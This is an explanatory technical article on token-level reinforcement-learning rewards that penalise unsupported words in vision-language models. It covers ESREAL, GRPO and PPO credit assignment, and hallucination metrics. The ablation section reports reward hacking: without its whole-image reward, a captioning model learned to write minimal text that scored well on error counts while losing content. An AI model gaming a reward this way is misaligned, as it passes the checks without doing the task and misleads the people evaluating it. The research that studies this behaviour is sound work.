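# Token-level rewards that penalise words without visual support in vision-language models

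## How a reward can reach a single word

A vision-language model takes an image and some text and writes text in reply, such as a caption, an answer to a question or a page of reasoning about a chart. These models regularly describe things that are not in the image. Developers try to correct this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an optimiser makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually the whole response gets a single score, so an invented object in a good answer is rewarded as much as the accurate words around it. Token-level rewards instead put a separate penalty or weight on individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that the model generates one at a time. ESREAL did this for image captions in 2024, and more methods followed in 2025 and 2026, many of them for models that reason about diagrams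 and mathematical problems.

### Why a model writes "racket" when there is none

Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how a vision-language model is usually built in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*. An encoder turns the image into vectors, and a connecting layer links them to a language model, which writes the text. At each step, the language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

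No step in this loop checks the new token against the image. The image influences the token probabilities, but so do strong patterns the language model learned from its training text. For example, a photograph might show a woman on a tennis court with empty hands. Once the caption reads "A woman on a tennis court is holding a", the word "racket" is very likely from the text alone, and the model will produce it unless the image counts strongly against it.

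In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) measured this pull of the preceding words. They trained one model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then compared both with the captioners' mistakes. For a plate of broccoli to which one captioner had added a fork, the image-only model proposed bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table, while the text-only model proposed fork, spoon and bowl. Captioners that invented more objects tended to make errors closer to the text-only model's guesses. Invented objects appeared late, on average at the sixth word of a nine-word caption, and often followed a related word, such as "sitting" before a nonexistent dining table or "kitchen" before a nonexistent sink. When the researchers blocked one captioner from naming absent objects, the words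 after the blocked one changed 47.3% of the time, so an invented object does affect what follows it. Current models are much larger than these captioners, but they still choose each word based on the image and the words already written.

### Visual support and visual dependence

A statement has visual support when the image shows it to be true. Visual dependence is how much hiding or corrupting the image changes the model's prediction of a token. The two are easy to confuse, and several methods from 2025 and 2026 measure dependence as a proxy for support.

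Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-modal Reinforcement Learning*, define the dependence of a token as

S = KL( πθ(· | s, I) ‖ πθ(· | s, I′) )

where πθ is the model with parameters θ, s is the question and the text so far, I is the image, and I′ is a version of the image with the information taken out. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they part. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens See Equally*, block the language model's attention to the image instead, and estimate the divergence from the one token the model wrote. If r is that token's probability without the image divided by its probability with it, the estimate is r − 1 − ln r. Some invented probabilities show how it behaves.

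| Token | Does the image support it? | Probability with image | Probability without | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue", of a sky that is blue | yes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| "70", read off a gauge that shows 10 | no | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.43 |
| "the" | it claims nothing | 0.99 | 0.98 | below 0.001 |

The true word, "blue", scores almost nothing because anyone could have guessed it without the image. The misread number, "70", scores far above the rest because the model did take it from the image, but misread it. "The" scores low for a reason unrelated to truth. A training rule that treated low dependence on the image as a sign of invention would therefore penalise "blue" and "the" and encourage "70".

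Dependence still gives some information about whether a word is true. Ye and colleagues had a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, caption 5,000 photographs, sorted the object words into real and invented ones, and found higher average dependence for the real ones. That fits the fork and the racket, which come from expectation. But a difference between averages doesn't justify judging a single word by its score. *PRPO* (2026), which presents another method of this family, also found that in a related 7-billion-parameter model, a substantial share of the tokens with strong visual dependence were highly sensitive to small, meaningless changes in the pixels.

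### One number for the whole response

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, write the basic update of this kind of training, the policy gradient, in one line:

g = E[ ∇θ log πθ(aₜ | sₜ) · Aₜ ]

For a language model, aₜ is the token at position t and sₜ is everything before it, including the image. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction to move the parameters to make this token more likely. Aₜ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected the token turned out. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it, with a stronger effect the further the advantage is from zero. Token-level methods work entirely by changing Aₜ for particular tokens.

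Schulman and colleagues' proximal policy optimisation (PPO) refines the policy-gradient method. It replaces the log-probability with ρₜ, the token's probability under the new parameters divided by its probability under the old ones. It then maximises the smaller of ρₜAₜ, where Aₜ is the token's advantage, and the same product with ρₜ clipped between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage beyond 1.2 times its old value does not increase the objective further in that round of updates. PPO accepts a reward at every token, and it turns rewards into advantages by training a second network, the value function V, to predict the reward still to come.

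Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) dispenses with the value function, which is typically about as large as the model in training. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, has the model write several responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. Response i with reward Rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

and every token in the response receives that same Aᵢ. In much of the recent work on vision-language models the reward is simply 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

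Suppose we ask the model what colour cap the woman on the court is wearing. The cap is white, there is a bench behind her, and she is holding nothing. The model writes four responses.

| Response | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|
| She is holding a racket and wears a white cap. White. | 1 | +1 |
| Her cap is white. White. | 1 | +1 |
| She stands in front of a bench in a grey cap. Grey. | 0 | −1 |
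| The cap looks blue. Blue. | 0 | −1 |

The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. "Racket" gets +1, so training makes the model somewhat more likely to invent a racket, and reinforces that word exactly as strongly as "white". "Bench", which is true, gets −1 because its response failed for another reason. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies the same problem of unsupported explanations being reinforced when they appear in rewarded responses. In *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Liu and colleagues (2026) are concerned with cases like "bench", because a method that gives extra weight to valid observations also penalises them more whenever the later reasoning goes wrong.

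Over many groups, these errors partly cancel. If "racket" appears as often in wrong answers as in right ones, the updates that make it more likely roughly offset those that make it less likely, and the model keeps inventing it about as often as before. The outcome reward discourages inventing a racket only if doing so leads to more wrong answers, and the colour of a cap does not depend on a racket. The size of the updates also varies between questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2025 textbook, points out that dividing by the standard deviation inflates advantages where the rewards barely vary. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the one correct response gets an advantage of +1.73, so an invented word that happens to appear in a rare correct response is reinforced more strongly than it would be on an easier question.

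A correct answer also doesn't show that the model used the image. In *Thinking with Deltas* (2026), a model trained with DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, averaged 55.8% across six multimodal benchmarks with the images and 56.3% from the text alone. On questions like these, rewarding correct answers doesn't distinguish a model that reads the image from one that guesses well, which may be part of why some models trained to reason hallucinate more.

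Most recipes also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty uses the same divergence as the dependence score, but it compares the new model with the reference instead of comparing predictions with and without the image. PPO usually subtracts β log(πθ/π_ref) from the reward at each token, so a token that is four times as likely under the new model as under the reference has its reward reduced by 1.39β. *DeepSeekMath* moves the term from the reward to the loss, which keeps it out of the advantages. The penalty is usually meant to stop the model from over-optimising an imperfect reward. In captioning, it also helps protect fluency, since the reference model already writes grammatical sentences. Ye and colleagues train without the penalty.

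### Three places to intervene

Suppose a detector has found that the word "racket" has no visual support. Training computes rewards, then advantages, then the update, and a developer can intervene at any of these steps.

ESREAL, introduced in *Exploiting Semantic Reconstruction to Mitigate Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024), gives a negative reward to each token suspected of lacking visual support and uses PPO to train the model on these rewards.

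Min and colleagues rescale GRPO's single advantage, A, at the tokens their checking model marks as wrong. Those tokens get A − α|A|, where α lies between 0 and 1, and unmarked tokens keep A.

Another method is to drop tokens from the update. Huang and colleagues multiply each token's term by 1 or 0, keeping only the 40% of tokens in a response with the highest visual dependence. This filter doesn't check whether a token is correct, so it would probably keep the misread "70" and discard "blue".

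A caption fragment of three tokens, "holding", "racket" and "outdoors", illustrates the difference. The response earns a reward of 1 at its end, with no discounting. An added penalty changes a token's return, which is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. PPO subtracts a value estimate from the return to get the advantage, but this example sets the estimate to zero to keep the arithmetic simple.

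| | "holding" | "racket" | "outdoors" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 1 at the end, nothing else | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty of 1 added at "racket" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Advantage of "racket" rescaled with α = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Racket" dropped from the update | 1 | no update | 1 |

The penalty reaches backwards. "Holding" came before the error, so the penalty is part of its future and its return falls as well. Rescaling changes the number at "racket" and nowhere else, and at α = 1 it amounts to dropping the word. (Every token shares the same parameters, so any update has side effects on other words. The table only shows where the training signal goes.)

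A trained value function V spreads the blame more selectively. PPO computes the surprise at each position, δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where γ discounts later rewards. It then gives each token its own surprise plus the later ones, shrunk by a factor of γλ per token of distance. If "holding" nearly always leads to "racket", the value estimate already drops when the model writes "holding", so that word gets much of the blame. If "racket" was only one of many possible continuations, the blame stays on "racket". At γλ = 0.95, a surprise ten tokens later is weighted at 60%, and one fifty tokens later at 8%.

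Whether a penalty should also affect earlier words depends on the word. In the 2018 examples, unsupported mentions of a dining table often followed "sitting". If nobody was sitting, "sitting" should receive some of the penalty. If somebody was, the penalty discourages a true word because it makes a false one more likely to follow, and the model can learn to avoid the subject altogether. Rescaling doesn't penalise the true word, but it leaves the model just as likely to reach the point where "racket" is the obvious next word.

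This effect can also occur outside PPO. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that scores each reasoning step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards, so a bad late step lowers the advantages of earlier tokens too. The effect depends on whether the algorithm adds later rewards to the advantages of earlier tokens.

Rescaling has its own limit. Under Min and colleagues' formula, no setting makes an invented word in a successful response less likely. In the four responses about the cap, α = 0.5 lowers "racket" in the first response from +1 to +0.5, so training still reinforces it, but less. With α = 1 it drops to zero. Rescaling helps in failed responses, where α = 0.5 lowers the word from −1 to −1.5. If "racket" appears once in a correct response and once in a wrong one, the two values now sum to −1 instead of cancelling.

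Some methods multiply each token's advantage by a weight and keep the average weight at one, so lowering one token's weight raises the weights of others. Ye and colleagues do this within each response, and Han and colleagues do it across a whole batch. A positive weight doesn't change the sign of the advantage, so doubling the weight of a well-grounded word in a failed response doubles its penalty. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by redistributing credit only in rewarded responses. In failed responses, every token keeps the full negative advantage.

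The drawback of dropping tokens from the update is that the model learns nothing from them. In the experiments of *Bridging Perception and Reasoning* (2026), updating only the image-dependent tokens did worse than updating all tokens, because the words that carry the reasoning went untrained. Huang and colleagues report gains from their own filter, which they combine with a reweighting of whole responses, so whether dropping tokens helps seems to depend on how it is done.

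### Why a penalty changes which caption is best

Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to guide learning, but a well-known failure is that the learner collects these rewards without reaching the goal. Klassen (2016) illustrates this in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its destination. If the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction to speed up learning, the bicycle can earn more by riding in circles than by arriving. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated bicycle that received a bonus for driving towards the goal, and no penalty for driving away, circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

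Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, a potential, to each state. If the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

then every behaviour that is optimal with the addition is optimal without it, and the other way round. Without discounting, the reason is short. The additions along a path telescope to Φ(end) − Φ(start), and with Φ fixed at zero in the end state that total is the same for every path. A cyclist who collects 3 points for approaching the goal must pay them back on the way out. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can change the optimum in some environment, unless one makes further assumptions about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) has since strengthened the converse.

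A penalty on ungrounded words almost has this form. Let the state be the text so far, and let Φ be minus the number of ungrounded words in it. Writing "racket" then lowers Φ by 1, and F equals the penalty. But Φ has to return to zero when the response ends, so a proper potential-based scheme would cancel every penalty at the final token. No one does this, nor should they, because a caption with three ungrounded words would then receive the same total penalty as a caption with none.

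The penalty is meant to change which caption is best, because a reward for the right answer alone does not discourage the model from inventing a racket. But without a refund of the penalty, the optimum is no longer guaranteed to stay where it was, and the new optimum may be a caption the designer did not intend. Suppose naming a wrong object is penalised by c, naming a correct one earns b, and the model has probability p of being right about the next object. Naming the object raises the expected reward when pb exceeds (1 − p)c, that is, when p is above c/(b + c). If b equals c, the model should name the object whenever it is more likely right than wrong. If b is zero, it should never name an object it has any doubt about. "A person outdoors" then gets the highest possible score, and so does an empty caption. Kim and colleagues added a reward for the caption as a whole, partly to keep their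 model from avoiding penalties by leaving objects out.

The theorem covers only added rewards. Rescaling advantages or dropping tokens changes the update directly, and these methods have no comparable guarantee.

### CHAIR, coverage and fluency

A caption can score better by saying less, and detecting this takes at least three measurements. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, counts invented objects. The per-object version, CHAIRi, divides the number of invented objects by the number of all objects the captions mention. The per-caption version, CHAIRs, is the share of captions with at least one invented object; the original counted sentences, which was equivalent at the time. To determine which objects are in an image, CHAIR uses the 80 object categories of MSCOCO, a collection of annotated photographs, along with human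 captions of the same images and a list of synonyms. It cannot detect a wrong colour, a wrong count or an object outside the 80 categories, but it remains a standard test. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses it in the now customary way, asking for a detailed description with a limit of 512 tokens.

Coverage is the share of the objects in the image that the caption correctly mentions. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) reports it as recall, to check that reducing hallucinations does not make captions leave out content. If a photograph contains a person, a ball, a chair and a bench, and the caption mentions a person, a ball and a tennis racket, CHAIRi is one third and coverage is one half. Shortening the caption to "a person outdoors" lowers CHAIRi to zero, a perfect score, but also lowers coverage to one quarter. The right balance between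 coverage and accuracy is partly a matter of taste. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study of visually impaired users in which some preferred fuller captions and others preferred more correct ones.

Fluency is whether text is grammatical and reads naturally, regardless of its content or accuracy. Papers often use a proxy for it, the overlap between the model's caption and reference captions that people wrote for the same image. BLEU counts how many of the caption's word sequences occur in the references, ROUGE measures how much of the references the caption recovers, and CIDEr compares the two with extra weight on distinctive phrases. These scores depend on wording, content and length all at once, so a well-written caption that uses different words or details from the references scores badly, while a clumsy one that contains the expected phrases can score well.

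A caption that invents an object can score higher on CIDEr than an accurate one. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scores 0.87, although there is no bench. A caption that mentions only the woman talking on the phone scores 0.54. They also compared five captioning models before and after reinforcement learning with CIDEr as the reward. All five scored higher on CIDEr afterwards, but the share of captions with an invented object rose in three of them, in one case from 8.4% to 13.6%, stayed level in one and fell slightly in another.

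An overlap score such as CIDEr can be a poor measure of fluency. When one model was trained to write captions that a second network could not distinguish from human ones, its CIDEr score fell by a fifth, from 100.4 to 79.3. Yet people in an earlier study had rated its sentences as comparable in quality, and it also invented fewer objects. Judged by CIDEr alone, the training would seem to have damaged the model's prose. Testing for that damage requires readers, or a separate model, to judge the grammar and naturalness of the text without comparing it to any particular wording.

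## ESREAL: finding unsupported words by redrawing the image from the caption

Penalising the word "racket" in a caption requires a way to check whether the photograph contains one. CHAIR relies on human annotations, which most images lack. ESREAL, which Kim and colleagues presented at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2024, needs only the image. It generates a new picture from the caption and compares it with the original. If the caption wrongly mentions a racket, the new picture will probably contain one, and a search for a racket in the photograph should find nothing.

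Kim and colleagues check a caption by redrawing the image from it because objects are easier to separate in an image than in a paragraph. A long caption may mention a dog in the first sentence, the dog's colour in the third and its position in the fifth. The redrawn image shows all of this in one rectangle, which software can compare with the matching rectangle of the photograph.

### Draw, match, compare

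ESREAL detects unsupported words using three existing models. The image generator SDXL Turbo draws four pictures from each caption, because its output varies randomly and a single picture could mislead. Grounding DINO, which takes a phrase such as "guide dog" and returns a box around the matching part of an image, then searches each picture for the caption's phrases. It combines the phrases it finds into a single query and searches the original photograph for them. Finally, CLIP, which maps images to vectors so that similar images get similar vectors, measures how similar the two boxed regions are for each phrase.

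The penalties follow from these matches:

p_obj = −1 if the phrase has a match in the drawing but none in the photograph, otherwise 0

p_att = (sim − 1) / 2

p_rel = (cos − 1) / 2

Here sim is CLIP's similarity between the two boxes, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, one in the photograph and one in the drawing. Each arrow joins the box centres of the same two objects, which a sentence links with a positional word. Arrows that point the same way give a penalty of 0, arrows at a right angle −0.5, and opposite arrows −1.

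In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the caption of a street photograph describes an elderly man with a guide dog on his left, a red traffic light and some yellow taxis. Grounding DINO finds all of these in the image redrawn from the caption but finds no taxis in the photograph, so "taxis" gets −1. The traffic light in the photograph is green. CLIP rates the two lights as very different, and the attribute penalty is −0.6. The direction from the man to the dog differs by about 53 degrees between the two images, so ESREAL gives the word "left" a penalty of −0.2.

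If "red" is the wrong word in "red traffic light", ESREAL still penalises "light", because it detects that the object looks wrong but not which adjective is wrong. PPO reduces this problem because a penalty also lowers the returns of the words just before it, but those include "traffic", which is correct.

The relation penalty is the crudest of the three. It applies only to twenty positional words, such as "left", "above" and "behind", so it does not cover "holding" or "riding". An arrow across a flat picture also carries little information about which object is behind another.

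### The tennis racket, token by token

Kim and colleagues combine the penalties into one reward for each token:

rₜ = α(p_obj + p_att + p_rel) + (1 − α) r_rec − β log(πθ/π_ref)

The term r_rec applies only to the last token. It equals (sim + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, where sim now compares the whole photograph with the whole drawing. The last term is the usual KL penalty. The experiments used α = 0.8 and β = 0.001.

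In one caption, LLaVA, an open vision-language model, describes an elderly man in a suit standing on a porch and holding a tennis racket, with a bench in the background, but the image contains no racket. ESREAL gives "racket" −1, "man" −0.2, "bench" −0.3 and the whole caption +0.8. The rewards and returns below use an α of 0.8 and leave out the KL penalty.

| Token | Score | Reward after weighting | Return from this token on |
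|---|---|---|---|
| "racket" | −1 | −0.80 | −1.04 |
| "man" | −0.2 | −0.16 | −0.24 |
| "bench" | −0.3 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| last token | +0.8 | +0.16 | +0.16 |

Every word before "racket" also has a return of −1.04, because Kim and colleagues do not discount later rewards. The value function then distributes the penalty more selectively, with γλ at 0.95 as in the earlier example. Leaving out the racket would raise the caption's total from −1.04 to about −0.24, so the reward correctly encourages the model to omit it.

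The KL penalty hardly matters at this setting. It subtracts 0.0014 for a token that has become four times as likely as under the reference model. It would cancel the gain from avoiding the 0.16 penalty on "man" only if the model made a whole caption e¹⁶⁰ times as likely as it was before training.

### Correct words cost something too

The man is in the photograph, and Grounding DINO found both him and the bench there, but both words are still penalised. The attribute penalty is zero only if CLIP detects no difference between the box in the photograph and the box in the redrawn image, which will almost never happen when that image is based on only a few words. Even if "bench" is correct, SDXL Turbo has to draw a particular bench, and it will look different from the one in the photograph.

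A model can reduce this penalty by describing the bench more fully, so that the redrawn bench looks more like the original, which would be desirable. But it can also avoid the penalty entirely by not mentioning the bench.

The whole-image term, r_rec, is meant to penalise omission, but its weight looks too small relative to the token penalties. After weighting, r_rec can add at most 0.2 to a caption's total, while the word "bench" subtracts 0.24. Naming the bench would therefore lower the total even if it moved the whole-image score from the worst possible value to the best. "Man" subtracts 0.16, so naming him raises the total only if it increases r_rec by more than 0.8 before weighting. In terms of the earlier calculation, b is smaller than the penalty for a correct word, so the highest-scoring caption names very little.

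The value function does not fix this, because a continuation that names nothing still scores higher than one that names a real bench. The short training probably limits the damage. Kim and colleagues ran 800 updates at a low learning rate and trained small add-on matrices (a technique called LoRA) instead of the full weights, so the model never gets near the optimum of its reward.

### Fewer invented objects, slightly fewer real ones

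Kim and colleagues trained three models: LLaVA 1.5 (7 billion parameters), InstructBLIP (3 billion) and mPLUG-Owl2 (7 billion). They trained them on about 14,600 images from the Stanford Image Paragraph dataset and used its human descriptions, which average 61 words, only for testing. Each cell in the table gives the score before and after training.

| | LLaVA | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
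| CHAIR per caption | 0.64 → 0.43 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| CHAIR per object | 0.18 → 0.12 | 0.16 → 0.12 | 0.20 → 0.18 |
| Coverage | 0.45 → 0.42 | 0.36 → 0.34 | 0.44 → 0.44 |
| CIDEr | 4.52 → 9.10 | 5.99 → 7.85 | 3.71 → 3.99 |
| ROUGE-L | 21.55 → 23.02 | 22.68 → 21.90 | 21.46 → 21.46 |
| BLEU-4 | 3.08 → 3.72 | 3.51 → 3.56 | 2.94 → 2.96 |

The share of captions with an invented object fell by a third for LLaVA, by about a quarter for InstructBLIP and by 7% for mPLUG-Owl2. In Kim and colleagues' table, coverage fell for two of the models and stayed level for the third. This contradicts their statement that coverage improved and that the captions included objects the models had previously overlooked.

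However, the loss is small compared with the gain. If both scores count roughly the same mentions, LLaVA mentioned about 40% fewer invented objects and 7% fewer correct ones, while InstructBLIP mentioned about a third fewer invented objects and 6% fewer correct ones. A model that wrote less without getting better at choosing what to leave out would lose both kinds in equal proportion. So ESREAL did make these two models more accurate, although their captions lost a little content.

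Two other tests covered more than the objects that CHAIR can recognise. FaithScore uses a language model to break each caption into small factual statements and a second model to check them against the image. The share of descriptive clauses without an error rose from 74.0% to 78.5% for LLaVA and from 71.1% to 78.3% for InstructBLIP, but only from 71.7% to 72.0% for mPLUG-Owl2. Kim and colleagues also asked GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, to list the errors in captions of 200 test images. The average number of errors per caption fell from 2.06 to 1.52 for LLaVA, from 2.42 to 1.49 for InstructBLIP and from 2.51 to 2.32 for mPLUG-Owl2. FaithScore is the better evidence because it is a proportion, whereas a count per caption also falls when captions get shorter.

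CIDEr doubled for LLaVA, but all these scores are very low, so a change in length or style can move them a lot. In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues trained InstructBLIP on 32,000 images from MSCOCO and tested it on the same paragraph dataset as before. CIDEr rose to 8.31, higher than in the main run, while CHAIR per caption fell only from 0.48 to 0.45 and coverage didn't change. The better CIDEr score therefore didn't depend on removing many inventions. The run also suggests that much of ESREAL's benefit may come from training on images like those in the test.

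None of this measures fluency, and the sample captions give some reason to measure it. Kim and colleagues chose these captions as examples of success. In one, training removed LLaVA's error of placing some sheep on top of a pile of hay. But the new caption states twice that the field is full of sheep, adds that besides the sheep there are a few sheep in the background, and omits the old estimate of at least 13 animals. A caption of a yellow fire hydrant among green bushes lost both colours and the bushes, and now describes the hydrant as the only visible object right after mentioning a large tree. Other captions improved without such losses. One of a horse-drawn wagon no longer includes some invented cars and now mentions a canvas top and a dirt road.

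### What happens when only the penalties remain

Kim and colleagues retrained InstructBLIP with parts of the reward removed, and had GPT-4V count the errors per caption.

| Reward | Object | Attribute | Relation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ESREAL training | 1.23 | 0.14 | 1.05 | 2.42 |
| Full reward | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 1.49 |
| Without object penalty | 1.18 | 0.14 | 0.92 | 2.24 |
| Without attribute penalty | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 1.61 |
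| Without relation penalty | 0.85 | 0.07 | 1.28 | 2.21 |
| Without whole-image reward | 0.68 | 0.04 | 1.40 | 2.12 |
| Whole-image reward only | 1.15 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 2.26 |

Without the whole-image reward, the model learned to write minimal text. CIDEr fell by 51%, from 7.85 to 3.83, below the untrained model's 5.99. This is the reward hacking we would expect from the earlier arithmetic when b is zero. The collapsed model has the best object and attribute scores in the table, and its total error count is lower than the original model's, so someone who looked only at the error counts would conclude that the training had worked. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning*, included coverage in their reward to prevent this, and *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) describes a penalty for clauses that name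 nothing checkable.

Surprisingly, a term worth at most 0.2 per caption was enough to stop the collapse. Perhaps penalties for object words are usually smaller than in the racket example, or the model would still have collapsed in a longer run. The rise in relation errors to 1.40 is also odd, since the model writes hardly anything. Kim and colleagues attribute it to the loss of the only term that accounts for how objects interact.

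The attribute penalty contributes least. Removing it raises the total by 0.12 errors per caption, while removing either of the others raises it by more than 0.7. Since it is also the one that penalises correct words, it might be better to drop it, or to apply it only when the two boxes differ by more than some threshold. The ablation includes no coverage figures, so it doesn't show whether either change would restore the lost content.

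With only the whole-image reward, the total barely improves, from 2.42 to 2.26. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that rewards for individual tokens work better than one reward for the whole caption. But the experiment removes the detector's findings along with their placement, so it doesn't isolate the effect of placement. A fairer comparison would add up the same penalties and apply the sum at the last token, which would signal that the caption contained an error but not where. The ablation shows that searching for particular objects is far more informative than comparing whole pictures, but not how much it helps to apply the penalty at the exact word.

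### How often the detector is right

To test the reward, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 insert errors into the dataset's human-written captions and checked how often ESREAL penalised the altered caption more than the original. It did so for 78% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Using more drawings per caption raised the rate.

That figure probably makes ESREAL look better than it is. The instructions to GPT-4 include, as a model answer, a description of people riding horses on a beach with a sports car added. Invented objects that fit the scene, such as a racket on a tennis court, may be harder to catch. ESREAL also penalises the word for an added object whether or not the detector finds that object. If the comparison sums the penalties, an altered caption can therefore score worse even when the detector wrongly concludes that the added object is there. Ranking two captions correctly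 also does not show that the penalty fell on the right word.

Quite small differences in this rate went with large differences in the result. Kim and colleagues trained InstructBLIP with image generators of different quality:

| Image generator | Pairs ranked correctly | Errors per caption after training |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL Turbo, 1 step | 76% | 2.23 |
| SDXL Turbo, 4 steps | 79% | 1.49 |
| Hyper-SDXL, 8 steps | 80% | 1.32 |

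With the one-step generator, SDXL Turbo, ESREAL hardly improved on the untrained model's 2.42. The drawings need to follow the caption closely because the object penalty applies only to things that appear in the drawing. If SDXL Turbo leaves out the racket, the word "racket" gets no object penalty. Image generators have improved a good deal since 2024, so ESREAL would presumably do better with a current one. OpenAI's DALL-E 3 ranked 82% of the pairs correctly, but was too slow and expensive to train with.

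The search of the photograph can also go wrong, and a better generator wouldn't fix that. Grounding DINO often returns a box for something that is not there. *Segment Anything Model for automated image data annotation* (2024) reports several detections even for the meaningless phrase "lorem ipsum", mostly large boxes that cover much of the image. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026), the detector reported a person in 27% of 4,400 forest images that contained none, at a score threshold of 0.25. Forest floors seen from above are harder than most photographs, and a stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms. But when ESREAL's search makes this mistake, the penalty for an invented racket shrinks from −1 to a value based on CLIP's comparison of the two boxes. If that value were −0.3, the racket would be penalised no more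 than the real bench. The detector can also miss a small object that is in the photograph, in which case a correct word gets the full −1.

### Captions only, and models from 2023

ESREAL works only for captions, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. The text has to describe the whole image, because otherwise the drawing will differ from the photograph even if every word is accurate. An answer such as "70" to a question about a gauge contains nothing to draw, while a page of reasoning about a diagram includes too much that is not visual. Scoring one caption with four drawings takes 3.27 seconds on one GPU, or about 46 GPU-hours for InstructBLIP's 800 batches of 64 captions.

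The three models date from 2023, and newer models of similar size hallucinate far less. *Finding the Correct Visual Evidence Without Forgetting* (2026) compares several models on 500 MSCOCO images. LLaVA 1.5 named an absent object in 48.6% of its captions, compared with 20.8% for Qwen2-VL and 21.2% for InternVL3, whose captions were roughly as long. The rate for the newer Qwen3-VL was 51.6%, but its captions were almost four times as long as LLaVA's, and a smaller share of the objects they mentioned was absent from the image (9.8% against 13.5%). ESREAL therefore has less to correct in newer models. Its gains may also not carry over because mPLUG-Owl2, which had the highest error rate of the three, improved the least.

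Later researchers have kept the redrawing and dropped the penalties on single words. *CycleCap* (Krestenitis, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2026) trains newer models with GRPO and rewards each caption only for how closely the drawing resembles the photograph. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, object coverage rose from 72.3% to 76.9%, and the score on a hallucination benchmark that runs from 0 to 6, where higher is better, rose from 3.78 to 4.09. In ESREAL's ablation, the same kind of reward on its own had done little. The two experiments differ in almost everything, including the measure of similarity, and the choice of measure affected CycleCap's results. When Qwen2-VL-2B was trained with a measure that concentrates on visual structure, its hallucination score got worse, falling from 3.63 to 3.49. With CLIP it rose to 3.94, but coverage improved less than with the measure finally chosen. A whole-image reward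 seems to be good at getting a model to mention more, which ESREAL's penalties discourage.

*ReasonUni* (2026) trains models that can both read and generate images. It cut training time by about 60% by comparing the original image with the new one as internal codes, before decoding them into pixels.

*HalLoc* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2025), which shares an author, Minyeong Kim, with ESREAL, also checks single words but does not redraw the image. Park, Kim and Kim had GPT-4 insert errors into about 155,000 answers, instructions and captions, and recorded which words were wrong. A small network trained on these examples estimates the probability that each word is ungrounded. It needs no image generator, and it also works on short answers to questions, which ESREAL cannot handle.

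## FGAIF, TLDR and FiSAO: reward models that score phrases or tokens

Researchers can train a detector instead of redrawing the image from the caption. The detector reads a response alongside the image and marks the errors. It learns from text with errors that are already marked. To get this text, researchers have paid people to mark the errors, used other AI models to mark them, or added errors to correct captions themselves.

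### M-HalDetect: human labels for 16,000 descriptions

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) introduced the M-HalDetect dataset in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. They had InstructBLIP write four descriptions of each of 4,000 photographs. Ten annotators then marked stretches of the text as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", a class for subjective remarks such as a comment on the mood of a street.

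Gunjal and colleagues turned these labels into a reward model by replacing InstructBLIP's output layer with a classifier that predicts a passage's label at its last token. One version classifies sentences, with 79.2% accuracy. Another classifies shorter segments, with 83.9% accuracy, but that test used the annotators' segment boundaries. New text has no such boundaries, so only the sentence version could score it.

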